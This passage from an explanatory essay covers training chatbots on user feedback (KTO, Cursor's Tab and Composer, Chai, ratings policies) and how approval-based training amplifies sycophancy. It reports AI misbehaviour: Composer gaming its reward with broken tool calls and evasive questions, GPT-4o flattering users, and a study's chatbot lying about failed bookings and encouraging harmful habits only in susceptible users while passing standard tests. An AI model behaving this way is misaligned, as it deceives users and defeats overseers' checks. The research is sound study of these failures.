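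A language model can also be trained without a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a similar method for single labels. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Their prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that losses affect them more than equal gains. In one of their studies of gambles, the typical person weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains.

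Like the KL penalty, KTO measures how far training has changed the probability of an answer by the logarithm of the ratio between its new and old probabilities, here called r. It then compares r with a reference point z₀, which is the KL divergence itself. The value of an answer depends on whether users labelled it good or bad:

value of a good answer = λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀))

value of a bad answer = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r))

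Here σ is the logistic curve from the Bradley–Terry formula, β sets how quickly the value levels off, and the weights λ_D and λ_U set how much good and bad examples count. The loss is the weight minus the value, so the program lowers it by making good answers more likely and bad answers less likely. *SLIME* (2026), which proposes another training method, writes the loss for a bad answer in the simpler but equivalent form λ_U × σ(β(r − z₀)).

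The reference point stops the model from raising the value of good answers through indiscriminate change, so the model has to learn what is particular to those answers. Suppose β is 0.1, both weights are 1, and training makes a good answer ten times as likely, so r is 2.3. If nothing else about the model has changed much, z₀ is close to 0 and the value of the answer rises from 0.50 to 0.56. But if the model has changed so indiscriminately that z₀ is also 2.3, the value stays at 0.50.

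Calculating z₀ exactly would take too long, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it. They pair each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt, average r over these pairs, and use zero if the average is negative. When they left z₀ out, the model's score on a test of school mathematics fell by four points.

The logistic curve also limits the influence of examples that are extremely hard for the model to fit. The curve is steepest in the middle, and when β(r − z₀) is 5 or −5, its slope is only about a fortieth of the maximum. The limit is useful if someone pressed the wrong thumb, but some examples are hard to fit because the model is wrong, and Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may neglect those too.

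KTO matched or beat DPO on models with between 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, in experiments that split each preference pair into one good and one bad example. This was surprising because splitting the pairs discards the information about which answers were compared with each other. On a mathematics test, one model scored 53.5 with KTO and 40.0 with DPO, and it still scored 50.0 when trained with KTO on only one answer from each pair.

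KTO can also work when good examples are scarce. The researchers removed 90% of the good examples from one dataset, leaving about one for every ten bad ones, and raised the weight of the remaining good ones to 13.33 to compensate. KTO still did better than DPO trained on all the data. The researchers' rule is to choose weights so that the good examples together count for 1 to 1.5 times as much as the bad ones. If 0.1% of replies got hearts, each heart would need a weight of about 1,000 to 1,500, far higher than any they tested.

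Most of this evidence comes from preference datasets that the researchers converted into single labels. Someone had judged every answer in those datasets. When only a few users press a heart, giving those hearts more weight doesn't reveal what the users who pressed nothing thought. KTO makes single labels about as useful for training as preference pairs if the labels are good.

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) also trained a reward model without pairs. They extracted 186,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations with chatbots and treated them as levels on an ordinal scale, which keeps more information than a yes or a no.

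### Accepted and rejected code

Missing reactions are less of a problem for code suggestions. Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Ignoring it counts as a rejection. The programmer therefore labels nearly every suggestion in the course of her work.

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how Cursor uses these labels. To reduce distracting suggestions, the company trained Tab to make suggestions only when programmers were likely enough to accept them. It could instead have trained a separate filter to hide weak suggestions, as GitHub Copilot reportedly did in 2022 by skipping any that scored below 15%.

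In a simplified version of Cursor's scheme, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making the suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 30% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.05, so making it is better than staying silent. At 20%, the expected reward is −0.05, so silence is better. The break-even point is 25%. If acceptance adds a to the reward and rejection subtracts b, the break-even point is b / (a + b). To set it at 40%, Cursor could use rewards of 0.6 for acceptance and −0.4 for rejection. The real scheme is more complicated and also accounts for a suggestion's size, presumably because Tab could otherwise score well by offering only trivial edits.

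As with Facebook's weights for reactions, the labels can't determine these numbers. Someone at Cursor had to decide that one useful suggestion was worth three interruptions. But this choice is easier to judge than the weight of an angry reaction, because programmers can notice when the editor interrupts them too often.

This kind of training needs fresh data because the calculation assumes that the model being trained also made the suggestions. After every update, Cursor has to release the new version and wait for programmers to respond. Each round takes one and a half to two hours.

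Cursor reports that its new Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the old one and that programmers accept them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so if people used the editor as much as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions in total. For example, programmers who used to accept 30 out of 100 suggestions and ignore 70 would now accept about 30 out of 79 and ignore only about 49. These are the company's own figures, given without margins of error, but they are what we would expect from a reward designed to suppress weak suggestions.

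A programmer may accept a suggestion and delete the code ten minutes later, so acceptance doesn't prove that the suggestion was good. For Composer, which carries out larger tasks, Cursor also looks at what happens afterwards. It records how people respond to the current version, turns their responses into rewards, updates the model, and tests the result for regressions before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours. In a test with users, Composer's edits were 2.3% more likely to stay in the code after this training, and users were 3.1% less likely to send a dissatisfied follow-up.

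Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards. To read a file or run a command, it has to write a request called a tool call in the correct format. Cursor originally discarded examples with incorrectly formatted calls. Composer learned to write broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because discarded examples were never penalized. With Tab's simplified rewards, attempting a task with a 20% chance of success would give an average reward of −0.05, while a broken call would give 0. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

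The other reward hack was harder to recognise. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so the model could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a question instead. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is unclear, but the reward never discouraged further questions, and the share of responses with an edit began to fall steeply. Employees noticed this while monitoring the model and changed the reward.

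Both hacks relied on a kind of response that the reward left out. Tab's reward of zero for silence is deliberate, because silence is often the right choice, but for Composer, doing nothing useful had become safe by accident.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that training on real use makes such hacks more likely but also harder to get away with, because real users want to get something done and won't tolerate a model that cheats. They write that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition. That is true, but the reward may not capture what users want. Their argument works well for broken tool calls, which annoy everyone, but less well for code with a hidden security flaw, which a satisfied programmer may keep for years.

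### Rewarding long conversations

Chai Research trained on users' behaviour before Meta did. Its app lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine and colleagues, who worked on the app, took their labels from three user actions. In one version, a reply counted as engaging if the user carried on talking. In another, it counted as engaging unless the user pressed a button to get a different reply. The third source was a rating of one to four stars, which the app asked for on 5% of replies.

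The researchers trained a reward model on these labels without changing the chatbot. For each user message, the chatbot generated several replies and the reward model selected the one to send. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. As they increased the training set from 62,000 replies to 24 million, the gain in conversation length grew to about 50%.

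Long conversations suit an entertainment app, and Irvine and colleagues state that engagement is their aim. Conversation length would be a bad target for the tax chatbot, because a user who asks three more questions after a confusing first answer also makes the conversation longer.

Chai's labels and Meta's hearts reward nearly opposite behaviour. Chai gives a reply its label if the user keeps talking, whereas Meta's users often give hearts as they leave. Training on hearts halved the number of follow-up questions, and training on Chai's labels would presumably increase it. Yet each company treated its signal as evidence that users had liked the reply. A chatbot's behaviour after training on user feedback therefore depends heavily on which feedback the company collects.

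Meta has since become more cautious about such signals, at least in one product. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report on the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They tried five signals: whether the user continued within ten minutes, pressed a heart, pressed thumbs up, pressed thumbs down, or wrote feedback. They kept only the models that predicted continuation and thumbs up, and used them only to help select examples for the chatbot to imitate. They considered the signals too noisy for a larger role, even after extensive filtering, and say that how to use them in reinforcement learning is an open question.

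The main reward instead came from trained annotators, who compared pairs of replies by how engaging they were. Annotators' choices can be misleading too, so the researchers filtered the pairs by differences in length and emoji count to keep the reward model from learning to prefer long or emoji-filled replies.

Meta still judged each new version by whether it increased engagement. Between July 2024 and April 2025 it tested eight versions on users for seven days each, and seven did better than the version they were compared with. The largest increases were 8.8% in what the researchers call the breadth of engagement and 19.4% in its depth. So Meta left users' behaviour out of most of this product's training but used it to choose which model to keep. That gives the chatbot fewer chances to exploit quirks in the data, but the goal is still to increase engagement.

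### What developers do with ratings now

OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve the right to train on ratings. In June 2026, more than a year after it withdrew the GPT-4o update, OpenAI still allowed itself to train on conversations that users had rated, even if those users had opted out of training. The only conversations it may train on from these users are therefore those in which they chose to give feedback, which are unlikely to be typical.

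Businesses have more protection because OpenAI doesn't train on their data by default. An organisation that uses its models through the API has to switch on feedback sharing before its members can send feedback. According to OpenAI, members then see a thumbs-down button in the Playground, its page for trying out models. If that is the only button, OpenAI gets complaints from these users but no praise to compare them with.

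Anthropic's policy has changed more. Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) reported in December that the company didn't train on customers' conversations by default, but might do so if a user gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In August 2025 Anthropic told users on its consumer plans to choose whether it could train on their chats, and MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) gave 28 September as the deadline. Thumbs ratings, previously one of the few ways an ordinary conversation could enter the training data, now added only a little to a much larger supply of chats.

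Anthropic still has separate rules for thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. In June 2026, its *Is my data used for model training?* stated that the company may use this feedback for research and for training its models, but doesn't combine it with the user's other conversations. This protects privacy but prevents Anthropic from using those conversations to work out whether someone who pressed thumbs down is hard to please. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for training*, the company may also train on commercial customers' conversations if those customers press thumbs up or thumbs down.

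These policies describe what the companies may do, but not how much ratings influence the finished models. Other sources of guidance clearly matter too. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants Claude to have, "plays a crucial role" in training. Outsiders can't determine how a company weighs such a document against users' ratings. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process, and notes that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model has released all of its human preference data along with the methods used to collect it.

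## How training on approval produces flattery and manipulation

The tax user would probably have rated a false "yes" above the correct "no". Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests. Training on approval can produce it even if people usually prefer the truth, because a slight preference for agreement can cause a much larger change in what a model writes.

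### How a slight preference grows

In RLHF, the language model maximises its average score minus a KL penalty. Suppose training has found the best possible balance between the two. Moving a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another then can't raise the total, so this quantity must be the same for every answer:

score − β × log(new probability / starting probability)

If it were higher for one answer than for another, moving probability towards the first would help. Rearranging gives:

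new probability = starting probability × exp(score / β) / Z

Z is the average of exp(score / β) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Now take a trait that an answer either has or lacks, such as endorsing a mistake in the user's question. Let a be 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for the others, so the average of a is the trait's share of all answers. The new share is the average of a × exp(score / β) / Z over the starting model's answers. Subtracting the old share leaves:

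change in share = covariance of a and exp(score / β), divided by Z

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and it is positive if they tend to be high together. When β is large, the penalty allows only small changes, exp(score / β) is close to 1 + score / β, and the formula simplifies to:

change in share ≈ covariance of a and the score, divided by β

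So training at first makes a trait more common in proportion to its covariance with the reward, whether or not anyone wanted the trait. (Meta's chatbot learned its goodbyes in much the same way.) *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves these results and applies them to answers that endorse a user's false belief.

Suppose the starting model endorses a user's mistake in 30% of its answers, and endorsements score 0.2 higher than corrections. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people would prefer the endorsement only 55% of the time. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.042, so with β at 1 the share should rise by about 4 percentage points, and the exact formula also gives 34%. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the weight of each endorsement by exp(0.2 / 0.1) = 7.39, and the new share is:

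0.3 × 7.39 / (0.3 × 7.39 + 0.7) = 0.76

Raters preferred answers that endorsed the mistake 55% of the time, and 76% of the model's answers now endorse it. The result also depends on the starting model. If it had endorsed the mistake only 1% of the time, the share would have risen to 7%. Shapira and colleagues note that when a model already assigns high confidence to the facts, whatever the user believes, there is almost no such tendency to amplify.

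Strong training can make a type of response more common even when its average score is low. Suppose corrections all score 0, nine in ten endorsements are clumsy and score −0.2, and one in ten is charming and scores 0.5. Endorsements average −0.13. With β at 1, their share of responses falls from 30% to 28%. With β at 0.1, which means stronger training, the weight of the charming ones grows 148-fold and the share of endorsements rises to 87%. A developer who checked the model after a little training might wrongly conclude that the reward discouraged sycophancy.

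Picking the highest-scoring of several answers has a similar effect without changing the model. If endorsements always outscored corrections, the pick from four answers would be an endorsement unless all four were corrections. If endorsements made up 30% of the model's answers, they would make up 1 − 0.7⁴ of the picks, which is again 76%.

Real training only approximates these formulas, because it uses reward models learned from limited data and doesn't reach the exact optimum. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that this could change the size of the effect.

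### Do people prefer agreement?

The formulas describe what happens if agreement scores higher, but not whether it does. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this on a public Anthropic dataset in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and used the features to predict which answer the contractor had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthful answers also did better, and no feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. But six points is slightly more than the preference that produced the 76% above.

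Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote answers that agreed with them or corrected them. The reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above a short correction 95% of the time. This figure overstates the effect of agreement, because each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts according to another reward model, while the corrections were plain sentences with no explanation. When the corrections included an explanation, the reward model usually scored them higher, although the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowd workers also usually preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably on the hard misconceptions. They couldn't look anything up, and they weren't judging replies to their own mistaken beliefs.

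Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 answers made a chatbot less likely to change its answer to suit the user's beliefs, and less likely to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to praise work because the user liked it. Some sycophancy was already present when this stage began, so earlier training had also contributed.

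A chatbot should agree with a user who is right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model judge both how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They applied this to Anthropic's dataset and two others: Chatbot Arena, which contains votes by visitors to a website that compares models, and Community Alignment, which contains choices by annotators in five countries.

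| Preferred answer was | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak, and often strongest where the user is right. This is good evidence against the idea that people simply like flattery. But even a weak preference may be enough to make a model trained on it flatter users. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in the first two datasets, compared with 55% in the example above. The researchers studied the labels without training a model on them, so they couldn't observe how much of this preference would carry over into a model as sycophancy.

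For mistaken claims about morality or relationships, the results differ across datasets. The more agreeable answer won more often than it lost by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in Anthropic's data, but lost slightly more often than it won in Community Alignment. One possible reason is that Chatbot Arena's voters choose what they personally like. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, because someone who shares a misconception will favour answers that repeat it. The datasets differ in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't test this conjecture. If the conjecture is right, sycophancy will be worse with thumbs ratings, since the rater is nearly always the person who asked.

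Shapira and colleagues also measured the preference in publicly available reward models. For factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Endorsements scored higher on average for 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large sets, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

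### Changing the reward

An obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a mistake. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest penalty that keeps training from making a model more sycophantic than it was at the start:

penalty = β × log(average weight of endorsements / average weight of corrections)

The weight is exp(score / β), and the penalty is zero if its calculated value is negative. In the first example, the penalty is 0.1 × log 7.39 = 0.2, which exactly cancels the advantage of endorsements and returns their share to 30%. The paper proves that no other model that meets the condition is closer to the one ordinary RLHF would have produced, so the rest of what the model learned changes as little as possible.

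They haven't tested this penalty, though they cite earlier work in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. The hard part is getting a program to detect both that the user is wrong and that the answer endorses the error, which an answer can do just by choosing facts selectively. If the detector misses subtle endorsements, training will favour them. Even a perfect penalty of this size would leave the model as sycophantic as it was before.

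Shapira and colleagues also see their results as a reason to rely less on human judgements and more on written rules or oversight by other models. But rules written by a model can also reward sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for qualities such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", and those for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong.

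The researchers then trained a small Llama model for 1,000 steps on an automated judge's scores. When the criteria favoured 20 such qualities, the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of its answers on average, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite qualities. The difference grew from 0.3 points after ten steps to 3 points at the end. That is still small, and the researchers had deliberately searched for qualities likely to cause trouble. When they chose 20 qualities at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

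### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, and according to OpenAI it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Late on Sunday the company changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

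The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial by itself, including the new reward for thumbs ratings, fresher data and new ways to use memory. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary reward is 0.2 lower for endorsing a user's mistake than for correcting it, while a reward based on thumbs ratings is 0.6 higher for endorsing it. The starting model endorses 30% of mistakes and β is 0.1, as before. The company uses a weighted average of the two rewards.

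| Weight of thumbs | Endorsements score, relative to corrections | Mistakes endorsed after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.20 | 5% |
| 20% | −0.04 | 22% |
| 30% | +0.04 | 39% |

The total changes sign at a weight of 25%, but the table shows that most of the damage from the thumbs reward can happen before that point. At 20%, the total still favours corrections, yet the model already endorses four times as many mistakes. Changes that seem safe separately can also add up to change the sign. If the total started at −0.20 and three changes each raised it by 0.08, any two would leave it negative, and all three would make it positive.

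OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good, but it had no required test for sycophancy. It ran A/B tests, which give the new model to a small number of users and compare their responses with those of other users, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, and has since called this the wrong decision.

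The A/B tests were a particularly poor check on this update. Among other things, they measured thumbs ratings, and the new reward had trained the model to earn good ones. A favourable result was therefore likely whether or not the answers had improved.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let them choose among several personalities. A few days later it added that it would test for sycophancy before each launch, block launches over problems such as deception or personality even when A/B tests looked good, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. These changes are sensible, but long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, so measuring it will expose flattery only if users get tired of it.

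OpenAI did not establish that the thumbs ratings caused the problem. It called its explanation an early assessment, and wrote only that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift. It also suspected that memory contributed, since memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases. Training the same update without the thumbs reward would be the natural test, but neither of OpenAI's posts describes such a comparison.

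The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for its November 2025 investigation of the episode. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model, but others overruled the team when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. This claim is stronger than OpenAI's own account, in which a few testers vaguely sensed that something was wrong. It also suggests that the company gave a lot of weight to engagement as well as ratings.

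Some of the trouble began before the update. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), The Star's reprint of the Times article, describes one of the first signs as a series of emails that OpenAI's leaders received in March from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, OpenAI had been optimising the chatbot to get people to use it more. The reward added in April is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

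### Learning which users to manipulate

OpenAI's case involved many changes at once, and researchers can't rerun it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled experiment in which thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were the only reward. They used language models to simulate users who rated a chatbot's answers, trained the chatbot on the ratings with KTO, and repeated the cycle. The chatbot was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that Meta had already trained to be safe.

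The researchers built four settings where they expected trouble. In one, users told the chatbot about a harmful desire, such as a temptation to take drugs, and gave good ratings if it encouraged them. In another, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, the booking system returned an error that the users couldn't see, and they gave bad ratings if the chatbot admitted the error. The third involved users who were unsure whether to do something harmful, and the fourth involved users with strong political opinions.

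Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use and violence, to claim that failed bookings had gone through, and to agree with extreme political views. Larger Google models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also developed harmful behaviour. When the researchers let the trained chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

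Not everyone would reward encouragement to take drugs, so the researchers repeated the first setting with only some users who did, and gave those users backgrounds that implied they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else proper advice. It could still do this when their backgrounds didn't describe them as gullible.

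So few users can matter because the exponential formula applies to each conversation separately. If the chatbot can tell from the conversation which kind of user is talking, the ratings of the other 98% don't affect how it treats the 2%. Suppose the 2% rate encouragement 0.2 above good advice and everyone else rates it 0.2 below. With the same starting share and β as before, the chatbot would end up encouraging 76% of the susceptible users and 5% of the others, or 7% of users overall. If it couldn't tell the two groups apart, it would encourage 6%, so a tester who looked only at the average would hardly notice the difference.

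The researchers ran into this problem on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, where their trained chatbots often scored about the same as the original. When only 2% of users were susceptible, there was no difference. Paid annotators are safer in this respect because a model normally has no information about which annotator will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

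Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence. They then had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter was clearly the best, and the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline cases the filter let through. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying and instead tried to talk users out of travelling, which is harder to detect.

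The main weakness of the study is that the researchers decided how the simulated users would rate, though experiments with real users would have been expensive and probably unethical. They concede that one setting is unrealistic, because its users have a good experience after taking the harmful action and so rate the chatbot more generously. They reply that a small minority of users who reward bad advice is enough to cause the problem, and that such a minority plausibly exists. This is a persuasive argument that the problem can occur, but it doesn't establish how often it occurs in real products, because companies combine users' ratings with rewards for safety and accuracy, and susceptible users may seldom give ratings at all.

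### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when language models are rewarded for winning customers, votes or attention. They had two models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o mini played 20 audience members, who explained their reactions and picked a version. The researchers then trained the model to write more like the winner and, in one variant, to predict what the audience members thought.

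The table shows the results for that variant. The first column gives how often the trained model beat the original, so 50% means no improvement. The other columns give the shares of messages that another model judged to misrepresent the product or contain disinformation.

| | Wins against original | Misleading before | Misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
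| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, although the researchers had told the models to be truthful. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another raised the reported death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80.

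Most of the increases are small in absolute terms, and they don't consistently accompany greater success. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading without selling noticeably better, while Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. The paper's summary makes the trade-off look clearer than it is by pairing a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure comes from the simpler kind of training, which raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%, and the 14% figure comes from the variant in the table.

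El and Zou also showed real people pairs of sales pitches, one from the trained Llama model and one from the original. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, almost exactly the rate in the simulation. So the training did make the pitches more appealing to people. This doesn't show that people were responding to the false claims, which appeared in fewer than 3% of the pitches. The models may have learned to write in a livelier style, with invented details as an occasional side effect. The only remedy El and Zou tested was the instruction to be truthful.

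### How sycophantic are current models?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models from five companies. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw a model into agreeing with something it shouldn't, such as a false claim or a distorted view of the user's own situation. The models agreed inappropriately with between 0.18% and 47.88% of the messages, and some of Anthropic's Claude models were close to zero. On average, they did so 34% of the time when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement and 14% of the time when the user seemed open to it.

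An automated judge decided which answers counted. It matched human judgements about 92% of the time, so small differences between models don't mean much, but a gap of nearly 48 percentage points is far too large to come from the judge's errors.

The problem has evidently shrunk in some models, but nobody can say by how much because researchers have kept changing the tests. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues told five chatbots that their answers were wrong and asked if they were sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. That task differed from responding to a single message, so the 98% can't be compared directly with the recent figures. The low scores still show that companies can train a useful chatbot that rarely gives in to this kind of message.

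The newest of the 14 models date from February 2026, and companies have released others since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports no new concerning alignment properties. This is the developer's broad judgement of its own product and can't replace an independent measurement of sycophancy.

Models may also score low partly because they don't know who is asking. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph description of the user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A description of somebody else made little difference. When a long run of unrelated science and mathematics questions separated the description from the message, the rate rose only 2.4 points above the original.

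The people in these descriptions were fictional, and real chatbots often have sparser and messier information about their users. But chatbots with memory collect such information, and OpenAI had already noticed that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse. A test that uses anonymous messages will miss this effect, just as the standard tests missed the chatbot that Williams and colleagues had trained to mislead one user in fifty.

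## Approval in the moment and what people value on reflection

Even if every user rated every answer without misclicking, and each rating captured exactly how pleased the user was, the user with the tax question would still give the correct "no" a low rating because it annoyed her. A chatbot trained on such ratings would still learn to tell people like her "yes".

The remaining problem is the gap between what people approve of in the moment and their considered judgement, which is what they would endorse after reflection, knowing the consequences. One cause is a lack of self-control, as when a man watches videos until two in the morning even though he knows he'll regret it. Another is a lack of information. The tax user would welcome a false "yes" because she doesn't know that it's false.

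### Two selves and one record of behaviour

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest has eaten nearly all of them. The guest may have loved the chips, or she may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, the host could refill it without worrying.

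In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self gets an average value of v from each post or video and gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item there is a probability q that she still wants more. Otherwise she has had enough and gets nothing from further items. But each item also has a probability p of appealing to her impulsive self, which moves on to the next one before the reflective self can consider leaving. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". The averages for a session are:

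number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items she wanted, and the second covers those she consumed on impulse after she'd had enough. The reflective self decides to open the app only if the net value is positive.

Suppose v is 2 and W is 1, so each item she wants is worth 1 more to her than what she gives up for it. At first q is 0.9 and p is 0. The platform then tries two changes. One raises q to about 0.93, perhaps by finding subjects that interest her for longer, and the other raises p to 0.8.

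| | Before | Interests her for longer | More moreish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items she wants | 10 | 14 | 10 |
| Items consumed on impulse | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Session length | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Net value to her | 10 | 14 | 6 |

Both changes lengthen her sessions from 10 items to 14, so a platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart. If it keeps making its content more moreish, her sessions will grow to about 20 items. At that point the net value is zero, and if the content becomes any more moreish, she stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

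Moreish content isn't always bad for people, since videos that hold our attention are often more enjoyable too. Suppose that as p rises from 0 towards 1, v rises in step from 2 towards 3. The net value then rises with session length until sessions average about 12 items, where p is about 0.68 and the net value peaks at 14.7. After that, the net value falls as sessions get longer, reaching zero when session length reaches its maximum of about 30 items.

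Engagement can be misleading even when nobody acts on impulse. If a platform raised q to 0.95 but lowered v to 1.3, the user would want 20 items, each worth 0.3 after subtracting W, for a total value of 6 instead of 10. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have been enough.

Session length doesn't distinguish users who still want more from those who are only hooked, so a platform can look for other evidence. If sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, the content is probably becoming harder to stop consuming. The platform can also insert a suggested break into the feed. Users who still want more will carry on, while those who were only hooked may leave.

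This is a theory, so it doesn't estimate how moreish any real feed is. It also makes two assumptions that matter for chatbots. The first is that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones, which is a value judgement that behavioural data couldn't confirm. The second is that users can accurately estimate what they get from a visit. A man who regrets his late nights can probably do that, but the tax user couldn't. She would be happy with a chatbot that said "yes", and would keep using it, until the tax office wrote to her.

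### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Session lengths don't show whether people acted on impulse or on reflection, so some researchers have asked them directly. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then shuffled the tweets together and asked the user about each one, including whether she wanted to see tweets like it.

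The chronological feed is the baseline because people choose whom to follow. If someone follows angry accounts, an angry feed may only reflect her own choice. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the engagement feed differed from that baseline.

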